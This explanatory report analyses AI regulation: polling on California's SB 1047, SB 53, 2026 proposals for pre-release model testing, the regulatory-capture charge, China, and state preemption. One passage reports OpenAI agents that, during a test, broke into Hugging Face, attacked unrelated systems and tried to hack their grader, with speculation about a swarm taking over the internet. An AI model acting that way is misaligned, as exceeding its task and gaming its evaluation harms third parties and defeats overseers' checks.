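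The remaining explanation is the questions, which differed in which companies they said the bill covered, whether they described its safety measures, whose arguments they included and what respondents had read just before. The Chamber also offered a "neutral" option, which may have attracted people who would otherwise have picked a side. Because the polls differed in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference mattered.

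A pollster could find out by assigning wordings at random. Suppose half the sample read that the bill covers "large developers" and half that it covers "small start-ups." Independently, half get the supporters' argument and half don't, and half read the jobs forecast first and half don't. This makes eight versions of the survey. With 1,000 respondents, each comparison would still be between two groups of about 500, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly

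1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 6.2 percentage points.

That is precise enough to detect any effect that could explain much of the gap. Neither side had much reason to pay for such a survey, since it would have shown how easily wording could change the results of that side's own polls.

### The poll a critic helped write

The AI Policy Institute wrote the September survey with Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Because Ball opposed the bill, the questions are less likely to have unfairly favoured it. His involvement doesn't correct any bias in the online panel, however, and he and the institute may both have overlooked something about the $100 million threshold.

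The first question gave one main argument from each side. Opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open models, while supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents supported the bill 62% to 25%, with majorities in favor in both parties.

The survey then gave fuller arguments against the bill, including that lawmakers should concentrate on harms AI already causes and leave long-term risks to the federal government. Asked which side they agreed with more, 54% of respondents chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. The fuller arguments probably persuaded some people, though part of the drop might come from asking about arguments instead of the bill. When the institute changed the question in the same way in its July poll, without adding new arguments, 57% agreed with the supporters, two points below support for the bill.

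Finally, respondents learned who was on each side. Supporters included most of the state legislature, Bengio, Elon Musk and a large labour union. Opponents included former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many start-ups and investors. 48% of respondents sided with the supporters, 33% with the opponents, and 19% were unsure. The 15-point lead has a margin of error of about 6 points after allowing for weighting, so the supporters' side was still ahead but no longer had a majority.

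Most of the change between the last two questions was among Democrats, whose agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while Republicans' went from 46% to 47%. This is consistent with people taking cues from politicians, because Pelosi and Breed are Democrats and Musk had endorsed Donald Trump. But the last question also included a warning about burdens on start-ups, so the names may not explain the whole change.

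The press release leads with the 62%, but the 48% may better predict how voters would react in a public fight over the bill, where they would hear the arguments and who was making them. The Chamber's 28% is closer to the support the bill might get if voters heard only from opponents.

### What is an opinion about an unfamiliar bill worth?

Few people probably knew much about SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. Wiener told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." If he was right, 74% of respondents took a side based on a description that didn't match the actual bill.

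The July survey also suggests that many opinions were not firm. While 59% supported the bill (22% were unsure), only 52% said Newsom should sign it (34% unsure), and 47% said their representatives should vote for it (38% unsure). Some people evidently liked the description but weren't confident enough to tell politicians what to do. In addition, 47% said that a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

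The surveys are fairly consistent if we read them as evidence of the kind of law people want. Californians liked the idea of large AI developers testing their models and submitting to audits, but disliked the idea of officials fining small start-ups. SB 1047 was much closer to the first, so the polls are better evidence of support for the bill than of opposition to it.

The polls are poor evidence about the bill's details. In July, 60% of respondents called its level of regulation "just right," but very few of them could have judged whether 10²⁶ calculations was a sensible threshold. A finding from early August deserves a little more weight because it concerns a principle people can understand. Voters preferred, by 69% to 17%, that the state enforce safety standards before any harm occurred instead of only holding companies liable after a catastrophe. Legislators nevertheless weakened the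 bill's provisions for enforcement before harm later that month.

### California's later laws

Newsom signed another of Wiener's AI bills, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require annual audits or the ability to shut a model down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

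Some opponents of SB 1047 objected much less to SB 53. Ball wrote about it fairly favourably, and OpenAI did not campaign against it as it had against SB 1047. Anthropic, which had said only that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, endorsed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce remained opposed. Andreessen Horowitz welcomed the provisions for start-ups but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop the technology. The revenue threshold had largely resolved the firm's complaint about small companies, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether to regulate models at all.

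In 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent review of AI. SB 1047 would have made such review compulsory, and SB 53 had left it out. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations certify that developers met safety standards, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors.

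## Pre-release review in 2026 and the charge of regulatory capture

SB 1047 would have let each developer decide whether its own model was safe enough to release. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a stricter system in which a national body would test frontier models before the public could use them. Opponents replied that the companies wanted this to protect themselves from competition.

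### Proposals from the heads of the labs

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had campaigned mostly for disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the dangers were now clear enough for binding regulation. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Under Amodei's plan, any model above a certain computing threshold would have to be tested for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could bring on the other three dangers sooner. Officials could run the tests, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government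 should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

OpenAI published its own blueprint, which would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for simply listing requirements that have to be met in sequence, and says the most important ones depend on earlier steps that OpenAI left out. Zoe Lofgren had raised a related objection to SB 1047, complaining that there were no standard tests for critical harm.

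In July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body to include independent technical experts, receive funding from the leading AI firms, and have up to 30 days to review each model. Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful," and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions."

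Companies would join voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Start-ups and universities whose models fell short of the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis would define the frontier by scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, whereas Amodei would define it by computing power.

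Some pre-release review was already happening. The government had pushed developers to submit models for testing a month before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed the wide release of their latest models under pressure from the Trump administration. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion" was not very sustainable.

### From Hugging Face to the White House

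The matter became more urgent in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of agents that attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, but he was extrapolating from behaviour that had occurred.

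The break-in also showed a weakness in the summer's proposals, because an inspector who examined models only before release could have arrived too late. In September Amodei therefore asked for outside evaluators to work inside each company, with an employee's access, and watch how it trained its models. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, and governments to seek wider agreement with countries such as China.

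Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make a committee of its board responsible for fixing problems. The signatories added that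 "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord was voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it set up no common auditor or single testing method. Several attendees of the White House meeting, including Microsoft's chief executive, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord includes independent review, but a company can ignore its auditor and release the model anyway, so the accord falls short of the moderate position.

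On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a powerful new model to help build its successors. Finally, they could not take capabilities past certain thresholds unless their safety measures had kept up.

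| Proposal | Who would test | What they would cover | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Government agency or authorised private testers | Models above a computing threshold | Government |
| Hassabis, July | Standards body paid for by leading AI firms, under federal oversight | Models above benchmark thresholds | The body, by withholding access to the US market, once the rules became compulsory |
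| White House accord, September | An outside auditor working with each company | The company's own safety controls | Only the company |
| Amodei, November | Government agency or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company | Training, internal use and release | Government |

None of these plans had become law when Amodei wrote his November essay. Terry (2026) describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review. People who wanted a ban also disliked the plan. In *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, published by the progressive outlet Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control." He and Bernie Sanders have written a bill to impose one.

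### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks had made the opponents' case in August, after the Hassabis proposal. Freedom Bunker, a partisan website that takes his side against Anthropic, reproduces his remarks at length. Sacks said calling the new body self-regulating was "a total fig leaf," because it would report to the government and approve models before release. He called it "a DMV for AI," after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. He said the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take years to approve new products, and that "China's gonna win if we do this." He also predicted "pure regulatory capture."

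Sacks is right about the fig leaf. A body is a regulator if a company needs its approval before selling a product in the United States, regardless of who pays its staff.

The seriousness of the queue depends on how much spare capacity the testers have. In the simplest model of a queue, with one testing team and models arriving at random, the average time from submission to decision is

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*),

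where *μ* is the number of models the team can test in a year and *λ* is the number that arrive. Suppose the team can test 24. If 12 arrive, the average time is a month. If 20 arrive it is three months, and if 23 arrive it is a year. A body with just enough staff to keep up would therefore produce exactly the delays Sacks expects.

Models could also arrive quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google alone rolled out four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A well-funded body could test several models at once, and lawmakers could set a deadline. But Hassabis's 30-day deadline would prevent a queue only if developers could release their models when the testers missed it.

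The comparison with drug approval is less convincing. Amodei complains in his June essay that drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he wants the FDA to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. But drug trials are slow partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, and testing whether a model can write malicious code involves no such wait.

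### How capture works

Economists have worried about regulatory capture for decades. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This happens because a rule usually matters a great deal to a few companies and only a little to everyone else, so the companies hire lobbyists and follow every detail while the public loses interest. Officials also depend on the companies for technical information and sometimes hope to work for them later. As a result, the details of a rule can serve the companies even if legislators meant to restrain them.

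In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists." In places that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers made money from the ban because their legal competitors had to close.

Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source developers. He expects the bootleggers to win, and cites the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest American banks grew larger.

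Andreessen's comparison leaves open whether the Baptists are right, because bootleggers could profit from a ban on alcohol even if alcohol did great harm. To refute the case for testing, he would need to show that the dangers are small or that tests don't reduce them.

The theory does make predictions about how companies behave. Ignoring its conscience, a company should support a rule when

*B* > *F* + *D*,

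where *B* is the extra profit from having fewer or weaker competitors, *F* is the cost of complying, and *D* is the profit it loses because the rule delays its own products. Much of *F* is a fixed cost, which is similar for large and small companies. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

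If large companies are trying to capture a regulator, we would expect them to favour rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small developers. We would also expect them to want companies that follow the rules to be protected from lawsuits, and federal law to override stricter state laws. They should have little reason to pay for campaigns against regulation. We would expect small companies to oppose the rules unless they are exempt.

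### What the companies have actually done

Exemptions count against the charge of capture. Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups and universities below the frontier, and Anthropic has pointed to exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it has supported. For an exempt start-up, *F* is zero, so the rule burdens only its larger competitors. The large companies would still have some advantage, because a start-up about to catch up with them would suddenly face the full cost.

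But a bill that appeared in October may fit the theory better. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks says Anthropic wrote a bill that treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. At $1 per 10¹⁸ calculations, the price used earlier for SB 1047, such a model would cost $10 million to train. Unless the bill has a second condition, such as SB 53's revenue threshold, it could cover well-funded start-ups, and would cover more of them as computing became cheaper.

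Sacks is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, so his description needs checking against the bill. If his description is accurate, the bill is the best evidence for capture among the 2026 proposals. But a low threshold could also reflect a sincere concern about safety, since Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought small models might be dangerous too. Sacks also conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," so his disagreement with Anthropic is narrower than his talk of a DMV suggests.

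Amodei's position on lawsuits and state laws is the opposite of what the regulatory capture theory predicts. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the November plan, explains that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. States could also pass stricter laws. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the reverse on both points.

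The large AI companies and their leaders don't all support the same rules, either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord but has also donated to Leading the Future, an industry-aligned super PAC. Shapira, whose podcast is on the safety side, cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. If strict regulation were an obvious way for OpenAI to make money, Brockman would have had little reason to fund the other side. But he may have expected a different kind of federal rule to suit the company better.

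Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work before any law required it to. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on future models. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial," because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These delays are some evidence of sincerity, though a company that had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion could absorb them.

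Critics have inferred regulatory capture from opposite claims about Anthropic's position in the AI race. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In November, one critic suggested that he wanted a slowdown because Google was getting ahead. Each claim could have been true when it was written. But if a company is guilty of capture for supporting rules whether it is ahead or behind, its position could never count in its favour, so the contents of the rules are better evidence of capture.

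The safety-minded newsletter writer Zvi offers another reply to the charge. He says AI companies discourage their employees from talking publicly about the risk of extinction, and that the most worried ones often feel they have to resign before speaking. If the companies had invented the danger to get favourable laws, they should want their staff to talk about it. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that the fear is marketing, but a weaker one against capture, since a company can believe in a danger and still shape the rules to suit itself.

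### Who would choose the testers?

A regulator can also serve a company because the people who run it have ties to that company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, alleges that the organisations likely to evaluate AI models are connected to Anthropic through funding, personal relationships and the effective altruism movement. It concludes that Anthropic's associates would end up controlling American AI development.

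Ties alone could not prove an allegation this broad. People who have studied AI safety for ten years will often know one another, just as aviation inspectors often know engineers at aircraft companies. But a competitor of Anthropic would have good reason to object if Anthropic's friends could read the competitor's secrets and delay its models. A law could address this by barring evaluators who have financial or family ties to any developer, or by using government testers, an option Amodei's plan allows.

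Hassabis's plan has a similar weakness, because the leading AI firms would pay for the body that tested them. He wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board, which would help. Lawmakers could also make the payments compulsory, so that a company couldn't threaten to withdraw its money after an unfavourable result.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up backed by Y Combinator, thinks the regulator is the danger. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off. This is somewhat unfair, since Amodei had asked in June for protection against arbitrary and political decisions. But he offered this only as a principle, and a developer whose product an official had blocked would want to know how quickly it could appeal and to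 whom.

### A suspicion that most people don't act on

Many Americans share the opponents' suspicion. In June 2026 Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, and 43% of respondents thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves. Only 9% thought the rules were mainly meant to protect the public, while 15% thought the companies had both aims equally and 33% weren't sure.

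Yet 89% of the same respondents supported independent review before deployment, so at least 32% must have suspected the companies' motives and still wanted the review. Their suspicion may have been one reason they wanted someone else to check the companies' work.

Karpf reaches this conclusion too, though he is not a technology libertarian and thinks a few unregulated companies racing for market share are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes." He objects to letting Amodei and his colleagues decide how the industry should regulate itself. Sacks and Karpf both warn against rules that AI companies write, but Sacks infers that the country needs fewer rules, while Karpf wants someone else to write them. The theory of capture can't settle which of them is right, because companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation.

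### Would China win?

Trump and Sacks both argue that safety rules would hand victory to China. In their view, the country with the best AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and the United States has only a small lead. They say reviews would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so China would eventually overtake the United States. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," Trump said when he signed the accord, according to IANS.

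Amodei accepts much of this. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and he thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He disagrees with Sacks about how much of that lead the country can safely give up.

How much a rule would help China catch up depends on what it delays. If a company must wait 30 days to release a finished model but can keep training the next one, its research hardly slows down. American customers would get each model a month later, but China would gain little ground in development. The China argument is therefore weak against the Hassabis plan, as long as models don't have to queue for review.

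This objection is stronger against Amodei's November plan, which would stop a new model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days. If the rule delayed each generation of models by that long and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-month lead would last two or three generations, and a twelve-month lead four to six. These figures are pessimistic, because researchers could do other useful work while they waited, but they show that the plan couldn't run for long without something to protect the lead.

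Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote Chinese access to data centres. He also wants better protection against theft and against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Insofar as Chinese companies distil American models, slower American progress would slow them too. But the plan depends on export controls, whose effectiveness depends on whether smugglers and foreign suppliers can get round them.

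Export controls also make his other aim, cooperation with China, harder to achieve. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a safety agreement with a country trying to keep them behind. ITPro reports that China called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

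Another reply is that China has its own reasons for caution. Zvi quotes an observer's account of a Senate hearing on rogue AI, where one senator argued that a tightly controlled communist society would never let such systems run wild, "so we're not really in a race." Another senator answered that China isn't concerned with human life. Neither remark is evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, but the first points to Sacks's assumption that China would keep going at full speed after an accident of its own.

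The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system can use it. If the United States built it first and then lost control of it, the country would gain nothing from being first. That is a good reason to use some of a lead for testing if loss of control is a real possibility, but it won't persuade people who think the risk is negligible.

Chinese models are a separate problem for every review plan. Hassabis's body could keep a foreign model off the American market, but it couldn't stop a developer abroad from releasing a dangerous model online for people in any country to download. Testing American models would reduce the danger from those models, but Americans would still need defences against foreign ones.

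### From testing to control

Opponents also argue that testing is the first step towards government control of computers and research. An article from the conservative website American Greatness, which Dossier republished in November 2026, makes this case and claims that "AI safety" really means "AI control." It relies partly on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety advocates who has tracked their proposals to monitor researchers, restrict computing and expand government enforcement.

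Some of the proposals are severe. According to Dossier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Nate Soares, wants an international agreement that would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor how people use them and restrict certain research. The founder of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed an international consortium with the exclusive right to do the most advanced research.

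But these proposals are meant to stop superintelligence, and a person can support testing without supporting any of them. Opponents who make the charge against the moderate position need to explain how testing would lead to such proposals. Dossier mostly asserts the connection, though it can be argued for.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability halves every year. A law that began with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would have to lower it to

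10²⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10²³

after ten years to keep covering that ability. At $1 per 10¹⁸ calculations, training such a model would cost about $100,000. A law that had begun with a handful of companies would now apply to university departments and small firms, and officials would need some way of finding out what they were doing with their computers.

Supporters of moderate rules can reply that governments don't have to extend testing to smaller developers as a dangerous ability gets cheaper. They could keep testing only the newest models and use the results to prepare defences, so that the ability is less dangerous by the time it is cheap. This could work for hacking, because software companies can fix the weaknesses that a test finds. It might not work for a biological weapon that has no good defence. In that case, falling costs would put governments under pressure to watch small developers, with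 or without a testing law.

The charge has some support because the advocates' demands have grown. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases, and he wrote that AI might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need harsher measures. By November he wanted the government to be able to block training as well, with a waiting period and limits tied to safety progress. Hassabis said his own approach "could be ratcheted up." Both men gave reasons, and the Hugging Face break-in was a good reason to review models before release. Still, a voter who accepts Amodei's June plan should expect him to ask for more.

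Supporters of testing and supporters of a ban openly oppose each other, which makes it much harder to argue that the two policies are parts of one plan. In the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the leaders of ControlAI signed a "MisAnthropic" statement. Dossier reports that they accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable."

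Dossier answers that both sides want to take power from individuals and give it to a central authority. That description is so broad that it also fits people who support driving tests. Because the advocates disagree with each other, anyone who tried to turn testing into a ban would face opposition from some of the people who had asked for the testing. A later government could still expand a narrow testing law for reasons of its own.

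Officials can also interfere with AI without a testing law. ITPro reports that the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 over security concerns. A law that listed four risks and let companies appeal might limit officials more than the present arrangement does, depending on how narrowly Congress defined the risks.

### Who pays for the argument

Each side accuses the other of running a paid campaign. Johnston (2026), who is on the safety side, examined the opponents in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) and sort them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or connecting AI safety with the "woke left." All nine had existed for some time and became much more common after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

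Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the All-In podcast or Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political groups involved. Others belonged to those groups, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, which Johnston calls a dark-money organisation (one that doesn't reveal its donors). He also found many posts by commentators with no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

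The posts show who was arguing and when, but they are poor evidence of who was paid to argue. One would expect the same sudden rise from people who were simply angry about a resignation that attracted 173 million views. Johnston searched for accounts that attacked AI safety, so his figures can't show whether the safety side was any less organised. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI.

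Some of the money on that side comes from Anthropic, which has a direct interest in the outcome. Amodei wrote in June that the company intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on model testing and job losses. Hot Air adds that Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency founder and a prominent effective altruist, was behind one of Anthropic's funding rounds. That was an investment in the company, so it is not evidence that he funded a campaign for regulation.

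Andreessen Horowitz would profit if the companies it invests in faced fewer rules, and Anthropic might profit if its competitors faced more. Both have spent money to promote their views. It is hard to compare what each side spends outside elections, partly because groups such as Alliance for the Future keep their donors secret.

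## State AI laws and the 2026 US elections

Most of the binding safety rules for frontier models in the United States are state laws, such as those in California and New York. Congress can override these laws through preemption, which means passing a federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Opponents of strict AI regulation have pushed for preemption since 2025. In 2026 both sides also spent heavily on the midterm elections, which tested whether people would vote in line with the opinions they had given pollsters.

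### The argument for one national rule

Federal preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more of companies than federal law does, or a floor, which lets states demand more but not less. A moratorium is harsher than a ceiling because it stops states from regulating even when Congress has written no rules.

The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily build a different version for each state. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes David Sacks on a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" that he thought would stifle innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute,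 a libertarian think tank, fears this patchwork could also make American AI less competitive.

The cost of a patchwork depends on how the rules differ. If obeying state *i*'s rules alone would cost a company *c*ᵢ, then the cost *C* of obeying all fifty is usually somewhere in the range

max(*c*₁, …, *c*₅₀) ≤ *C* ≤ *c*₁ + … + *c*₅₀.

Suppose complying with any one state's AI rules costs a company $1 million. If one safety report satisfies every state, the company spends $1 million in total. If all 50 states require different tests and forms, it spends $50 million. If two states' rules contradict each other, it can't comply with both, however much it spends.

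Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said at a debate that some online safety laws make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Those requirements nearly contradict each other, but state laws on frontier models have been getting more alike. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had legislators bring the state's RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Frontier developers therefore probably face costs nearer the bottom of the range, and the patchwork argument applies better to rules about privacy or age checks.

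A stronger argument for national rules on frontier models is that if companies apply California's standard everywhere, Californian legislators end up governing Texans who can't vote them out. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, said in the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety to the states.

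The main reply is that Congress hasn't written those national rules. Adam Thierer, the defender of permissionless innovation, told Roll Call (*What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026) that the chief objection to a moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing." Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said in the debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. That would give companies a single, strict standard, so a company that opposed it would be objecting to strictness and not just to the patchwork.

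### Attempts to override the states

Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Opposition to preemption was weaker than that count suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz and others kept pressing for preemption even though at most one senator voted to keep the moratorium. Supporters failed again later that year, when they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

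President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the plan depended on winning lawsuits and on states wanting the money.

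The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the task force was running by January 2026 but that the Commerce Department's review of state laws, due within 90 days of the order, had stalled. The pressure may still have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements.

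In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," though it would have let them keep general laws against fraud and local control over where data centres go. Some of the state laws at risk came from Republicans. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) notes that Texas had passed one with bipartisan support, and that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium.

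In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, they offered the states' defenders federal rules, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. The largest frontier developers would have had to publish a safety plan and test results, hire licensed auditors every six months, and pay up to $1 million per day for each violation.

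Many supporters of safety rules refused this deal, although it would have put much of the moderate position into federal law and accepting it would have been reasonable. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for AI rules, both objected to restricting states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software industry associations supported the draft. The audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

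The two sponsors split the draft into separate bills and put the frontier safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After the November elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the change. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not overridden any state's AI safety law, and the leading bill was moving toward leaving states more power.

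### Who do people want to regulate AI?

Three of the polls from earlier sections also asked about this, and they seem to disagree.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce, August 2024 (California) | 51% preferred federal regulation, 25% state regulation |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September 2024 (California) | 47% wanted the state to act if Congress did not, 34% wanted federal regulation only |
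| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (national) | 16% would bar states from regulating AI |

The three majority or plurality views are compatible, since one person could think AI is a national matter, want California to act until Congress does, and see no reason to forbid states from trying. Support for the federal side was 51% in one Californian poll and 34% in the other, whose question raised the possibility that Congress would do nothing. That wording may not explain the whole difference, because the pollsters differed in other ways too and the Chamber's survey was slanted against the state bill.

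The Chamber can correctly say that most people prefer federal rules, and the institute can correctly say that few want to stop the states. Neither figure shows whether people would accept the June 2026 draft, which would take some powers from the states in exchange for compulsory audits nationwide. Some of the Californians who preferred federal regulation would probably have liked that trade, and some who wanted the state to act might have liked it too.

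### Two campaign networks

Most of the AI money in the elections came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them.

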